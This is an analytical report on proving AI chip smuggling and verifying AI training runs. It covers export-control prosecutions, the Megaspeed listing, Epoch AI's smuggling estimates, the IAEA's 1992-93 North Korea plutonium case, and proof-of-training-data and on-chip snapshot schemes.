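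Hsu's case covers the seven links in an unusual way, because the offence was the export:

| Link | What prosecutors had in Hsu's case |
|---|---|
| Chip type | The goods themselves, some of which agents seized |
| Use in training | Not needed |
| Place | Shipments to China, Hong Kong and other destinations |
| Time | Dated shipments and payments |
| User | Not needed, because the accused was the exporter |
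| Rule in force | A licence requirement, and no licence |
| Knowledge | False descriptions of the goods and their recipients |

Smuggling a chip is a crime whether the buyer trains a model on it, resells it or never uses it. The Wire China reports that court documents identify a Chinese company that sought many of the chips. An investigator could use the company's name to look for a model trained on the chips, but prosecutors could convict Hsu without looking for one.

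The $160 million overstates how much computing reached China because it includes attempted exports. On 24 February 2025, for example, Commerce agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. The scheme involved more than 7,000 chips, according to CyberScoop, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only the 1,776 that the plea deal indicates reached China, about a quarter of the total.

The Wire China also notes that many of the chips were a model that, on the day of the announcement, the US government was allowing Nvidia to sell to China. The new policy doesn't excuse Hsu, because whether each shipment was lawful depends on the rules at the time.

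Other prosecutions rely on similar evidence. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations (Department of Justice, 2026). *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) draws on court records that describe seemingly legitimate companies, relabelled goods and stops in South-East Asia. Sentences can be short. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

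The prosecutors in Operation Gatekeeper had an advantage because the warehouses were in the United States and agents could arrest Yuan in Virginia and Gong in New York. The agents have no such access to a data centre in Inner Mongolia or the engineers who work there.

### How much proof each penalty needs

The US government can respond to a suspected breach by blacklisting a company, fining it or prosecuting it, and each requires a different amount of proof.

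| Response | Who decides | What they must find | How sure they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of government departments | Involvement in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or a significant risk of it | Reasonable cause to believe it, based on specific facts |
| Civil fine | BIS, or an administrative law judge if the company contests it | A violation, usually without any need to show intent | More likely than not |
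| Conviction under the 2018 law | A unanimous jury | A wilful violation | Beyond reasonable doubt |

A company can owe a civil fine for an honest mistake. If a distributor misreads a chip's specifications and ships it to Shanghai without the required licence, BIS can fine the distributor even if nobody at the company knew a licence was needed. A federal appeals court accepted this approach under an earlier export law in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

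However, some rules, such as General Prohibition 10 and the data-centre rule of November 2026, make knowledge part of the violation, so BIS must prove it even to impose a fine.

For a criminal conviction under the 2018 law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The smuggling offence in Hsu's and Gong's cases covers anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" exports goods contrary to law. Both offences require proof of the defendant's state of mind. False labels are very useful evidence of this, because a person who believes a shipment is legal has little reason to rename the goods.

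American courts generally ask jurors in civil cases whether each element is more likely than not. Six links that are each 80 per cent likely would all pass that test, but if they are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 26 per cent. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox. It matters less in a criminal trial, where each element must be close to certain.

The government needs much less evidence to put a company on the Entity List than to convict it. Section 744.11 of the export regulations requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company by majority vote, without a trial or a finding that the company broke any rule. The committee can also act on a risk of future conduct.

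### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing in South-East Asia, and its customers include Chinese companies. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

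Renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally lawful in that period, but Megaspeed is suspected of sending some of the chips themselves to China. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit, in storage, at a site Nvidia hadn't counted or with a lawful buyer elsewhere. In Epoch's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China.

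A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

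Commerce reportedly suspended its own inquiry in 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had asked for the pause, which fits the joint statement. Criminal investigators often ask a regulator to wait, because its questions could warn witnesses or let them coordinate their answers. The pause is therefore weak evidence either that Commerce was protecting Megaspeed or that it had found nothing. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the joint statement identifies no charges, specific rules or particular items.

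In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List, and said other departments had been pushing for a listing. President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Lutnick that his department had delayed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

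Commerce listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. One of the six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, a standard a company could meet without having diverted anything. The listing document doesn't identify the chips or their intended recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

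Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, most of which are made outside the United States. It lacked a footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made products. A Commerce official replied that existing rules already covered foreign-made AI chips. The foreign direct product rule for such chips applies worldwide, so the missing footnote probably matters little for Nvidia's products.

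Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). No court or regulator has found that it broke the rules. The company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. A full count, matched against the serial numbers in Nvidia's sales records, would do much to establish where the 50,000 chips are. Because Megaspeed is paying the firm, the count's value would depend on whether investigators could repeat it.

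### A fingerprint in court

A prosecutor who wanted to use DePue's fingerprint at trial would first have to convince a judge that it was reliable enough to present to the jury. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the party offering expert testimony to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably.

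Judges assess reliability with a list of questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The questions ask whether:

- anyone can test the method, and has done so
- other experts have reviewed it and the results are in print
- its error rate is known
- there are standards for carrying it out
- specialists in the field generally accept it

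No single answer decides the matter, and a judge can admit a method that isn't yet widely accepted.

DePue's method is strongest on testability, because an opposing expert could install PyTorch on a B300, enter the seed and check whether the chip reproduces DeepSeek-V4-Flash's surviving values. Its error rate is less certain, because 24 correct readings out of 24 are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent. It is weakest on publication and acceptance, because it became public only in November 2026 and outside groups had repeated little of the work.

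A blind trial could quickly give a better estimate of the error rate. A neutral laboratory could initialise 300 small models on chips of its choice and give DePue only the weights, without telling him which chips it used. If he identified all 300 correctly, the result would rule out error rates above about 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 5 per cent. The trial would cost little if it left out the training, but it would then test only how well he reads a layout, not whether starting values survive a long run or whether developers train on the chips that they use for initialisation.

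A judge might also admit the method but limit the expert's conclusions. In firearms cases, several judges have barred examiners from telling jurors that a bullet came from one gun to the exclusion of all others. A similar ruling might let DePue testify that V4-Flash's starting values match a B200 or B300, but not that DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled chips.

Methods that identify a chip from a model's answers would be much harder to rely on in court. A defence lawyer could quote Zhang and Foerster's own paper, in which the classifier did poorly on unfamiliar models.

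Rule 702 doesn't apply to a search warrant or a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. A fingerprint could therefore help persuade a judge to let agents search a server supplier's offices. Prosecutors might then use the supplier's invoices and messages to prove the case without the fingerprint.

### Secret evidence

If intelligence agencies know how DeepSeek got its chips, prosecutors must still prove it with evidence the jury hears. Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out how courts handle classified information in criminal cases.

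Before trial, prosecutors can ask the judge in private for permission to remove or summarise classified details in the material they give the defence. The judge then holds a hearing, which can be closed to the public, to decide which classified information either side may use. The government may offer an unclassified summary or formally admit a fact instead. The judge may accept the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If it doesn't, and the government still refuses to reveal the secret, the judge can exclude a witness or dismiss the charge.

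An agency that has intercepted a message about a chip delivery must choose between exposing its source and doing without the message at trial. The message is often more useful as a lead. If it gives investigators the date and the freight company, they can look for the shipping record, which prosecutors can show to a jury.

The Entity List committee doesn't face this difficulty. It can rely on classified reports that the listed company never sees, and the company's main remedy is to ask the government to take it off the list. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from the usual court review of government agencies. A listing can therefore rest on strong or thin evidence, and outsiders have little way to tell which.

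### Proven chips and estimated chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The 1,776 chips in Hao Global's plea are about 0.3 per cent of the central estimate.

Between these numbers lie the public allegations, which Epoch collected from indictments and press investigations:

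| Source | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Super Micro employees | About 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | About 111,000 | Press reports, no charges |
| All public allegations in Epoch's table | About 282,000 | Mostly unproven in court |
| Epoch's estimate of all smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Statistical model |

Nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total comes from allegations about Super Micro employees and Megaspeed. Prosecutors accuse the Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. According to Epoch, the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth of servers arrived in China. If a jury acquitted the employees and Megaspeed accounted for its missing chips, most of the alleged total would disappear.

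Epoch made two estimates and combined them. One starts from chips that left the lawful supply chain, and the other from sellers in China's grey market, how many there are and how much each sells. The approach through the supply chain has to guess how much smuggling never comes to light. A simplified version of the calculation is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

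If half of the 282,000 arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. The total rises to 1.4 million if they detect 10 per cent and falls to 176,000 if they detect 80 per cent. Epoch based its central guess of about 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The grey-market approach gave a median of 700,000, compared with about 530,000 for the detection-rate approach. This is some reassurance that the guess isn't wildly wrong, though the two estimates aren't fully independent because they share some cases.

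C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, used individual records to find that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Earlier, with *The New York Times*, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Unlike Epoch's total, these records identify purchasers, but they cover few chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

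The same report discusses Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports and its unclear ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* treats all $4.6 billion as hardware that moved to China. C4ADS's summary supports only the claims that Megaspeed imported the hardware into South-East Asia and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

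The gap between the 1,776 smuggled chips that prosecutors have proved and the estimated 660,000 is good evidence that a lot of smuggling goes unpunished, but it doesn't show who received the chips. Reported buyers range from universities that bought a few dozen chips between them to an electrical appliance company that ordered about 2,400 through a broker. American courts are also reluctant to hold one party responsible based on general probabilities alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver blamed a bus company for forcing her off a road where it held the only bus franchise. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the franchise alone was not enough to show that the bus belonged to the company.

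The same difficulty applies to the models with Blackwell fingerprints. DePue's figure of 12,000 chips for five training runs equals about 27,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of Epoch's central estimate, so the grey market could easily have supplied them. But Chinese companies could also have trained the models on chips rented abroad, which Epoch doesn't count. A prosecutor would still need an invoice, a shipping record or a witness to connect any one company to smuggled chips.

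## A breach found from samples: North Korea's plutonium, 1992 to 1993

The smuggling prosecutions relied on paperwork, but inspectors have also caught a government by analysing what it produced. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, took samples at a North Korean plant. The samples indicated that the plant had separated plutonium more often than North Korea had admitted. In April 1993 the agency's Board of Governors found that the country had broken its obligations.

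### One campaign in 1990

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Members without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check all their nuclear material under a separate safeguards agreement. North Korea's took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late, as Fischer (1997) notes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. On 4 May it submitted an Initial Report listing its nuclear material and installations.

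Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor and must be chemically separated from the used fuel before it can be used in a weapon. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, and an unfinished separation plant nearby. According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), North Korean officials said the plant had separated about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in spring 1990. That is too little for even a crude bomb. The officials also mentioned a few grams separated in a laboratory in 1975.

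Inspectors collected plutonium and waste from the plant and wiped the insides of its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, other European countries and the United States analysed the samples.

### Dating plutonium by its americium

Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241. Purification removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate. *A New Evaluation of the Half-life of 241Pu* (Wellum, Verbruggen and Kessel, 2009) gives plutonium-241 a half-life of 14.325 years, the time in which half of any quantity decays. Americium-241 has a half-life of 432 years, according to *Determination of 241Am in Environmental Samples* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2022), so nearly all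 of it remains after a few years.

If the purified plutonium contained no americium at first, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom after t years is

R = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

After one year about 4.7 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed, which leaves 4.7 americium atoms for every 95.3 of plutonium-241, a ratio of 0.05. The table shows the ratios that a laboratory would have found in mid-1992:

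| Plutonium separated in the middle of | Age | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 year | 0.05 |
| 1990 | 2 years | 0.10 |
| 1989 | 3 years | 0.16 |
| 1975 | 17 years | 1.3 |

The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the sample, so a smear from a glove box is enough. Albright reports that the IAEA's results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

*Radiochronometry Guidance* (Williams, Gaffney and Kristo, 2016), a manual from an American weapons laboratory, explains that the method gives a maximum age, because any americium left over from purification makes the material look older. Plutonium purified in 1990 would look like 1989 material if it had started with 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241. But leftover americium can't make plutonium look younger, so the 1991 date was harder for North Korea to explain. Mixing could also mislead an analyst, since a smear with equal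 amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would have a ratio of about 0.10 and look like 1990 material.

Americium dates only the most recent purification. North Korea could in principle have purified its 1990 plutonium again in 1991, which would have produced the later date without any new fuel being processed. To rule that out, the laboratories needed a different measurement.

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

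The share of plutonium-240 rises as fuel is irradiated for longer, and chemical purification barely changes it. If all the material came from the same rods, the declared plutonium should have had the same share of plutonium-240 as the traces in the waste and glove boxes. The shares differed, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The analysis also suggested that the fuel had been in the reactor for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea had declared, so each rod would have contained more plutonium.

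North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. Mixing in old plutonium also makes a sample look older, so the 1975 experiment couldn't account for the 1991 date. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its explanations.

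Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because isotope ratios are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. They thought North Korea might have processed extra fuel from a small research reactor, which would have given at most a few tens of grams, or taken many more rods from the main reactor, which could have given several kilograms.

Albright estimated the larger amount from the reactor's power:

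plutonium per year (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, and C is the share of its full output that it achieves over the year. At 25 megawatts and 80 per cent, the reactor would make about 6.6 kilograms a year. Outsiders had to guess C, just as they have to guess utilisation when estimating how many chips a training run needed. American officials knew that the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload at least half its fuel. Albright concluded that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

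### The buried waste and the refusal

The missing waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, Albright's range would imply 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres.

American satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have stored nuclear waste. One was a building near the separation plant. Early images showed two storeys and trenches that could have held pipes from the plant, while later ones showed earth piled around the lower storey. Inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw a one-storey building with military equipment inside. The other site had the distinctive layout of a Soviet-designed waste store, and North Korea had since covered it with earth and planted trees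 on it.

North Korea refused further access, saying that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. The Board viewed the images in a closed session, so the United States could persuade other governments without publishing its evidence. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by an American national laboratory, the former IAEA official Rich Hooper recalls that this was the first time the Board had seen third-party information. The Board had previously opposed using information that not every country could provide. The officials who accused Moonshot in 2026 had no comparable body to show their evidence to.

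On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the agreement allowed if existing information was "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". On 25 February the Board called access "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month. North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the treaty. Blix replied that withdrawal took three months and that the safeguards agreement applied until then.

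The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the reason was that North Korea continued to deny inspectors access to information and places that the agreement entitled them to see. The samples had justified the request for that access. The Board added that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had built a bomb or hidden a particular amount of plutonium.

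### After the finding

On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply. The resolution imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but in August it let inspectors do only part of their work, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records.

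In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions, because their irradiation would show whether the fuel dated from 1986 or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly and offered rods from the storage pond instead. The agency declined, because the unloading had destroyed the record of where each rod had been in the reactor, which was needed to interpret its isotopes.

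The IAEA suspended its technical aid, worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency. The United States pressed for sanctions, then dropped the effort after former President Jimmy Carter visited North Korea. Under a deal signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Fischer notes that inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the waste sites. The IAEA's January 2003 *Report by the Director General* states that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration. Inspectors had been unable to visit any North Korean site since April 2009, according to the agency's 2022 report, as quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

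The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea during the crisis of 1993 and 1994, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI chips, credits the discrepancies found there with leading to international sanctions. The proposal presents the IAEA's system as a model, but this case is a much better model for detecting a breach than for ending one.

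### What an AI agreement would need

The IAEA could compare its samples with a detailed declaration that North Korea was obliged to make. Chinese developers don't have to declare their training hardware to the American government, so a Blackwell fingerprint may have no declaration to contradict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a system in which declarations come before verification, but governments would need a reason to join it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the nuclear treaty offers countries peaceful technology in return for accepting safeguards, whereas American export controls require Chinese companies to go without chips and offer them nothing in return.

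Published weights are easier to sample than plutonium, but no agreement lets inspectors examine unpublished weights or enter a Chinese data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member country. Each would need consensus in the Executive Council, so any one Council member could block it. In North Korea's case, Blix could request a special inspection himself, and the Board then backed him without a vote.

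The greatest difference is in the physical evidence. Plutonium-241 decays at a rate its owner can't change, so it can help date a sample. A model's weights are numbers, which any computer can store without any trace of when or where they were calculated. DePue's fingerprint is the nearest equivalent, but developers can easily avoid it, and it doesn't give a date.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) notes that no industrial process can stop minute traces of material from escaping, and that filters only reduce them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares monitoring a data centre's power to environmental sampling. The comparison is weak, because a swipe sample taken in 1992 could reveal work done in 1989, whereas a power meter records nothing from before its installation.

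Chips are physical, so inspectors could count them much as the IAEA counts nuclear material. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, but adds that such research needs relatively few chips. To check what the chips had computed, inspectors would need training records that they could recompute.

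American export law does not treat a Chinese developer's silence as a breach, and DeepSeek's failure to answer Reuters proved nothing about its chips. The data-centre rule of November 2026 is closer to the safeguards agreement, because unanswered questions can count against a supplier, though not against a developer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes closer scrutiny of developers that miss scheduled reports or use computing power in ways that don't match their declarations. Developers that continued not to comply would lose their certification. An agency with those powers could penalise a developer for refusing access without first proving which chips had trained its model.

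## When the developer must keep records

If a developer keeps a training transcript, an inspector has better evidence to test than the finished weights. The transcript's most useful part is its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers have proposed several ways to check a transcript but have tried them mostly on small models.

### Re-running parts of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a model's owner to prove that it did the training, for instance after a theft. During the run, the owner saves the weights every k steps and records which examples each step used. It also keeps a hash of those examples, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash. The owner encrypts the record, signs it, and can publish the signature with a time stamp.

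The verifier first checks how the run began. If the prover claims a random start, a statistical test checks whether the earliest weights look like fresh random values. In experiments, the weights of one image-recognition model failed this test after about seven training steps, and those of another failed after one. A prover that started from another company's model must also supply a proof for that model, and so on back to a random start.

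The verifier then picks the pairs of neighbouring checkpoints with the largest changes between them, where a false record should be easiest to spot. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k training steps between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Because chips round differently, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded weights.

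This tolerance works only over short stretches of training. Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated run drifted from the original, as a fraction of the distance between two models that started from different random values. For the smaller model, the drift was about 0.001 after one step and 0.96 after the whole run, so a full repeat was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the data kept the drift well below that.

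Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, report that attackers can forge such proofs efficiently.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues define a stricter standard called proof-of-training-data. A protocol meets it if the verifier has at least a 1 − δ₁ probability of accepting the true training transcript, and at least a 1 − δ₂ probability of rejecting a transcript that lists data other than what produced the finished weights. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

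Proof-of-training-data has to hold even against a prover that uses more computing than the original run took, whereas proof-of-learning only has to defeat a cheater who uses less. This matters for agreements between states, since a government might be willing to pay for a second run to hide the first. Choi and colleagues do not prove that their tools meet their own definition, and they describe the tools as heuristics and invite others to break them.

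A prover that could choose the starting weights and the order of the data freely would have room to make a false account fit. The protocol removes that freedom by calculating the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The prover chooses the random number r, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order form a validation set, which the prover must leave out of training.

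Changing one bit of one training example gives a new seed, which produces new starting weights and an unrelated order of examples. If a developer trained on forbidden data and later claimed to have used a harmless dataset, that dataset would require a different order, and the saved checkpoints would not match it.

A small change to the protocol could also help date a training run, since published weights carry no date. If the verifier supplied r on the day training began, the run could not have started earlier. A time-stamped hash of the final weights would show the latest day it could have ended. These dates could show whether a run on rented chips took place before or after the data-centre rule of November 2026.

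The same protocol could destroy the evidence that DePue uses. Verification is simplest if the public generator gives the same starting weights on every chip, but then those weights no longer depend on the chip's layout.

### The model's short memory

For a little while after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well. Choi and colleagues use this to test whether each checkpoint really followed the data that the prover names. They measure the memory of an example d as

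M(d) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss is 3.0 on unseen text and 2.8 on d, M is 0.2. In an honest run, M is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then fades.

The verifier samples the examples that the prover claims to have used between two neighbouring checkpoints, and calculates how much M rose for each one over that interval. It then counts the examples whose rise was greater than the median for the whole training set. If the prover had not trained on the claimed examples in that interval, about half of them would be above the median. The probability of at least 70 out of 100 being above it by chance would be about 1 in 25,000.

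A related test estimates the largest share of the claimed data that the prover could have skipped. It sets a threshold at the rise in M that 10 per cent of validation examples fall below. If only 2 per cent of the claimed examples in a segment fall below that threshold, the prover skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, of that segment.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three published models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, and in the smallest it was faint near the end of training. This is encouraging for large models, but the biggest now have more than a trillion weights, and the effect might depend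 on training methods that have since changed.

They then simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | Memory test | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined and reported as one | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | The weights change unusually far at the join |
| Invented checkpoints, calculated as averages of real ones | The expected peaks are missing | Validation loss can look normal |
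| Extra data that the prover did not report | Finds nothing | The weights change too far, and re-running the segment gives a different result |
| Reported data that the prover did not use | Separates even 5 per cent skipped from honest training | Re-running can confirm it |

The third case matters most for rules on dangerous training, because a developer that wants to hide something will usually have trained on more than it reports. The verifier can't use the memory test to look for text it doesn't know about, so it has to re-run segments. In the experiments, re-running exposed the addition of 5 per cent computer code to a single segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still escape detection.

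The checks take about 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training. The verifier runs the model on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the training data, and running a model takes about a third as much computing as training it on the same data (4 × 0.01 ÷ 3). For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, that would be about 35,000 GPU-hours, which 256 H800s could complete in under six days. Re-running suspicious segments would add to this.

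The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the developer can't hash those attempts before the model makes them. This is a large gap now that developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The verifier also needs access to the data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can approximately repeat parts of the run.

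### Snapshots on the chips

A transcript covers only the runs that a developer reports. Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should also keep a record. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work and copy the piece of the model in its memory to storage that the owner controls. It would then either save a hash of that piece on the chip or sign the hash and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. If the owner could predict these moments, they could swap in harmless weights just before each copy was made.

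An inspector would later pick chips at random and, for each one, compare the serial number with a register, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would have to produce the piece of the model that each hash was computed from, and a transcript of the training that produced it. The two sides would check the transcript on a small cluster that both trust, with no outside connection, so the inspector would learn whether it passed without seeing the data or the weights.

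The snapshot would link a specific chip to a specific run at a specific time, which none of the evidence from published weights can do. Shavit adds that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so a cheating prover would have to commit to a false transcript without knowing how it would be tested. Refusing to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt, but the North Korean case shows that refusal must also have consequences.

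Owners physically possess their chips and could tamper with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's report that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in security features of Intel's and AMD's chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in hardware they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese owners would also have to trust logging software from an American chipmaker. Shavit relies on physical inspection to find tampering, since most attacks on a chip leave visible damage.

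### How many chips to inspect

The formula for sampling a data centre's records also works for chips. If a share f of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run and hold a snapshot of it, an inspector who checks n chips at random finds at least one such chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. A chip that worked on a run for 75 days would then have a 99.9 per cent chance of holding one, so f is almost the same as the share of chips that took part. For a company with 100,000 chips, the inspector would need to check:

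| Chips in the forbidden run | f | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 (DePue's estimate for Kimi K3) | 4.5% | 51 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The company gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If inspectors check 51 chips every 75 days, they have a 90.4 per cent chance of discovering a run that uses 4,500 chips for 75 days. Spreading the same work over 750 days on 450 chips lowers this only to 90.0 per cent, because the inspectors come ten times during the run instead of once. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same but more chips hold at least one.

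Checking the whole world's chips takes more work. Shavit considered a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. A 90 per cent chance of catching the run within a month of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips.

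The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't incriminate anyone, because the owner could have stopped there.

### An exact replay on a different chip

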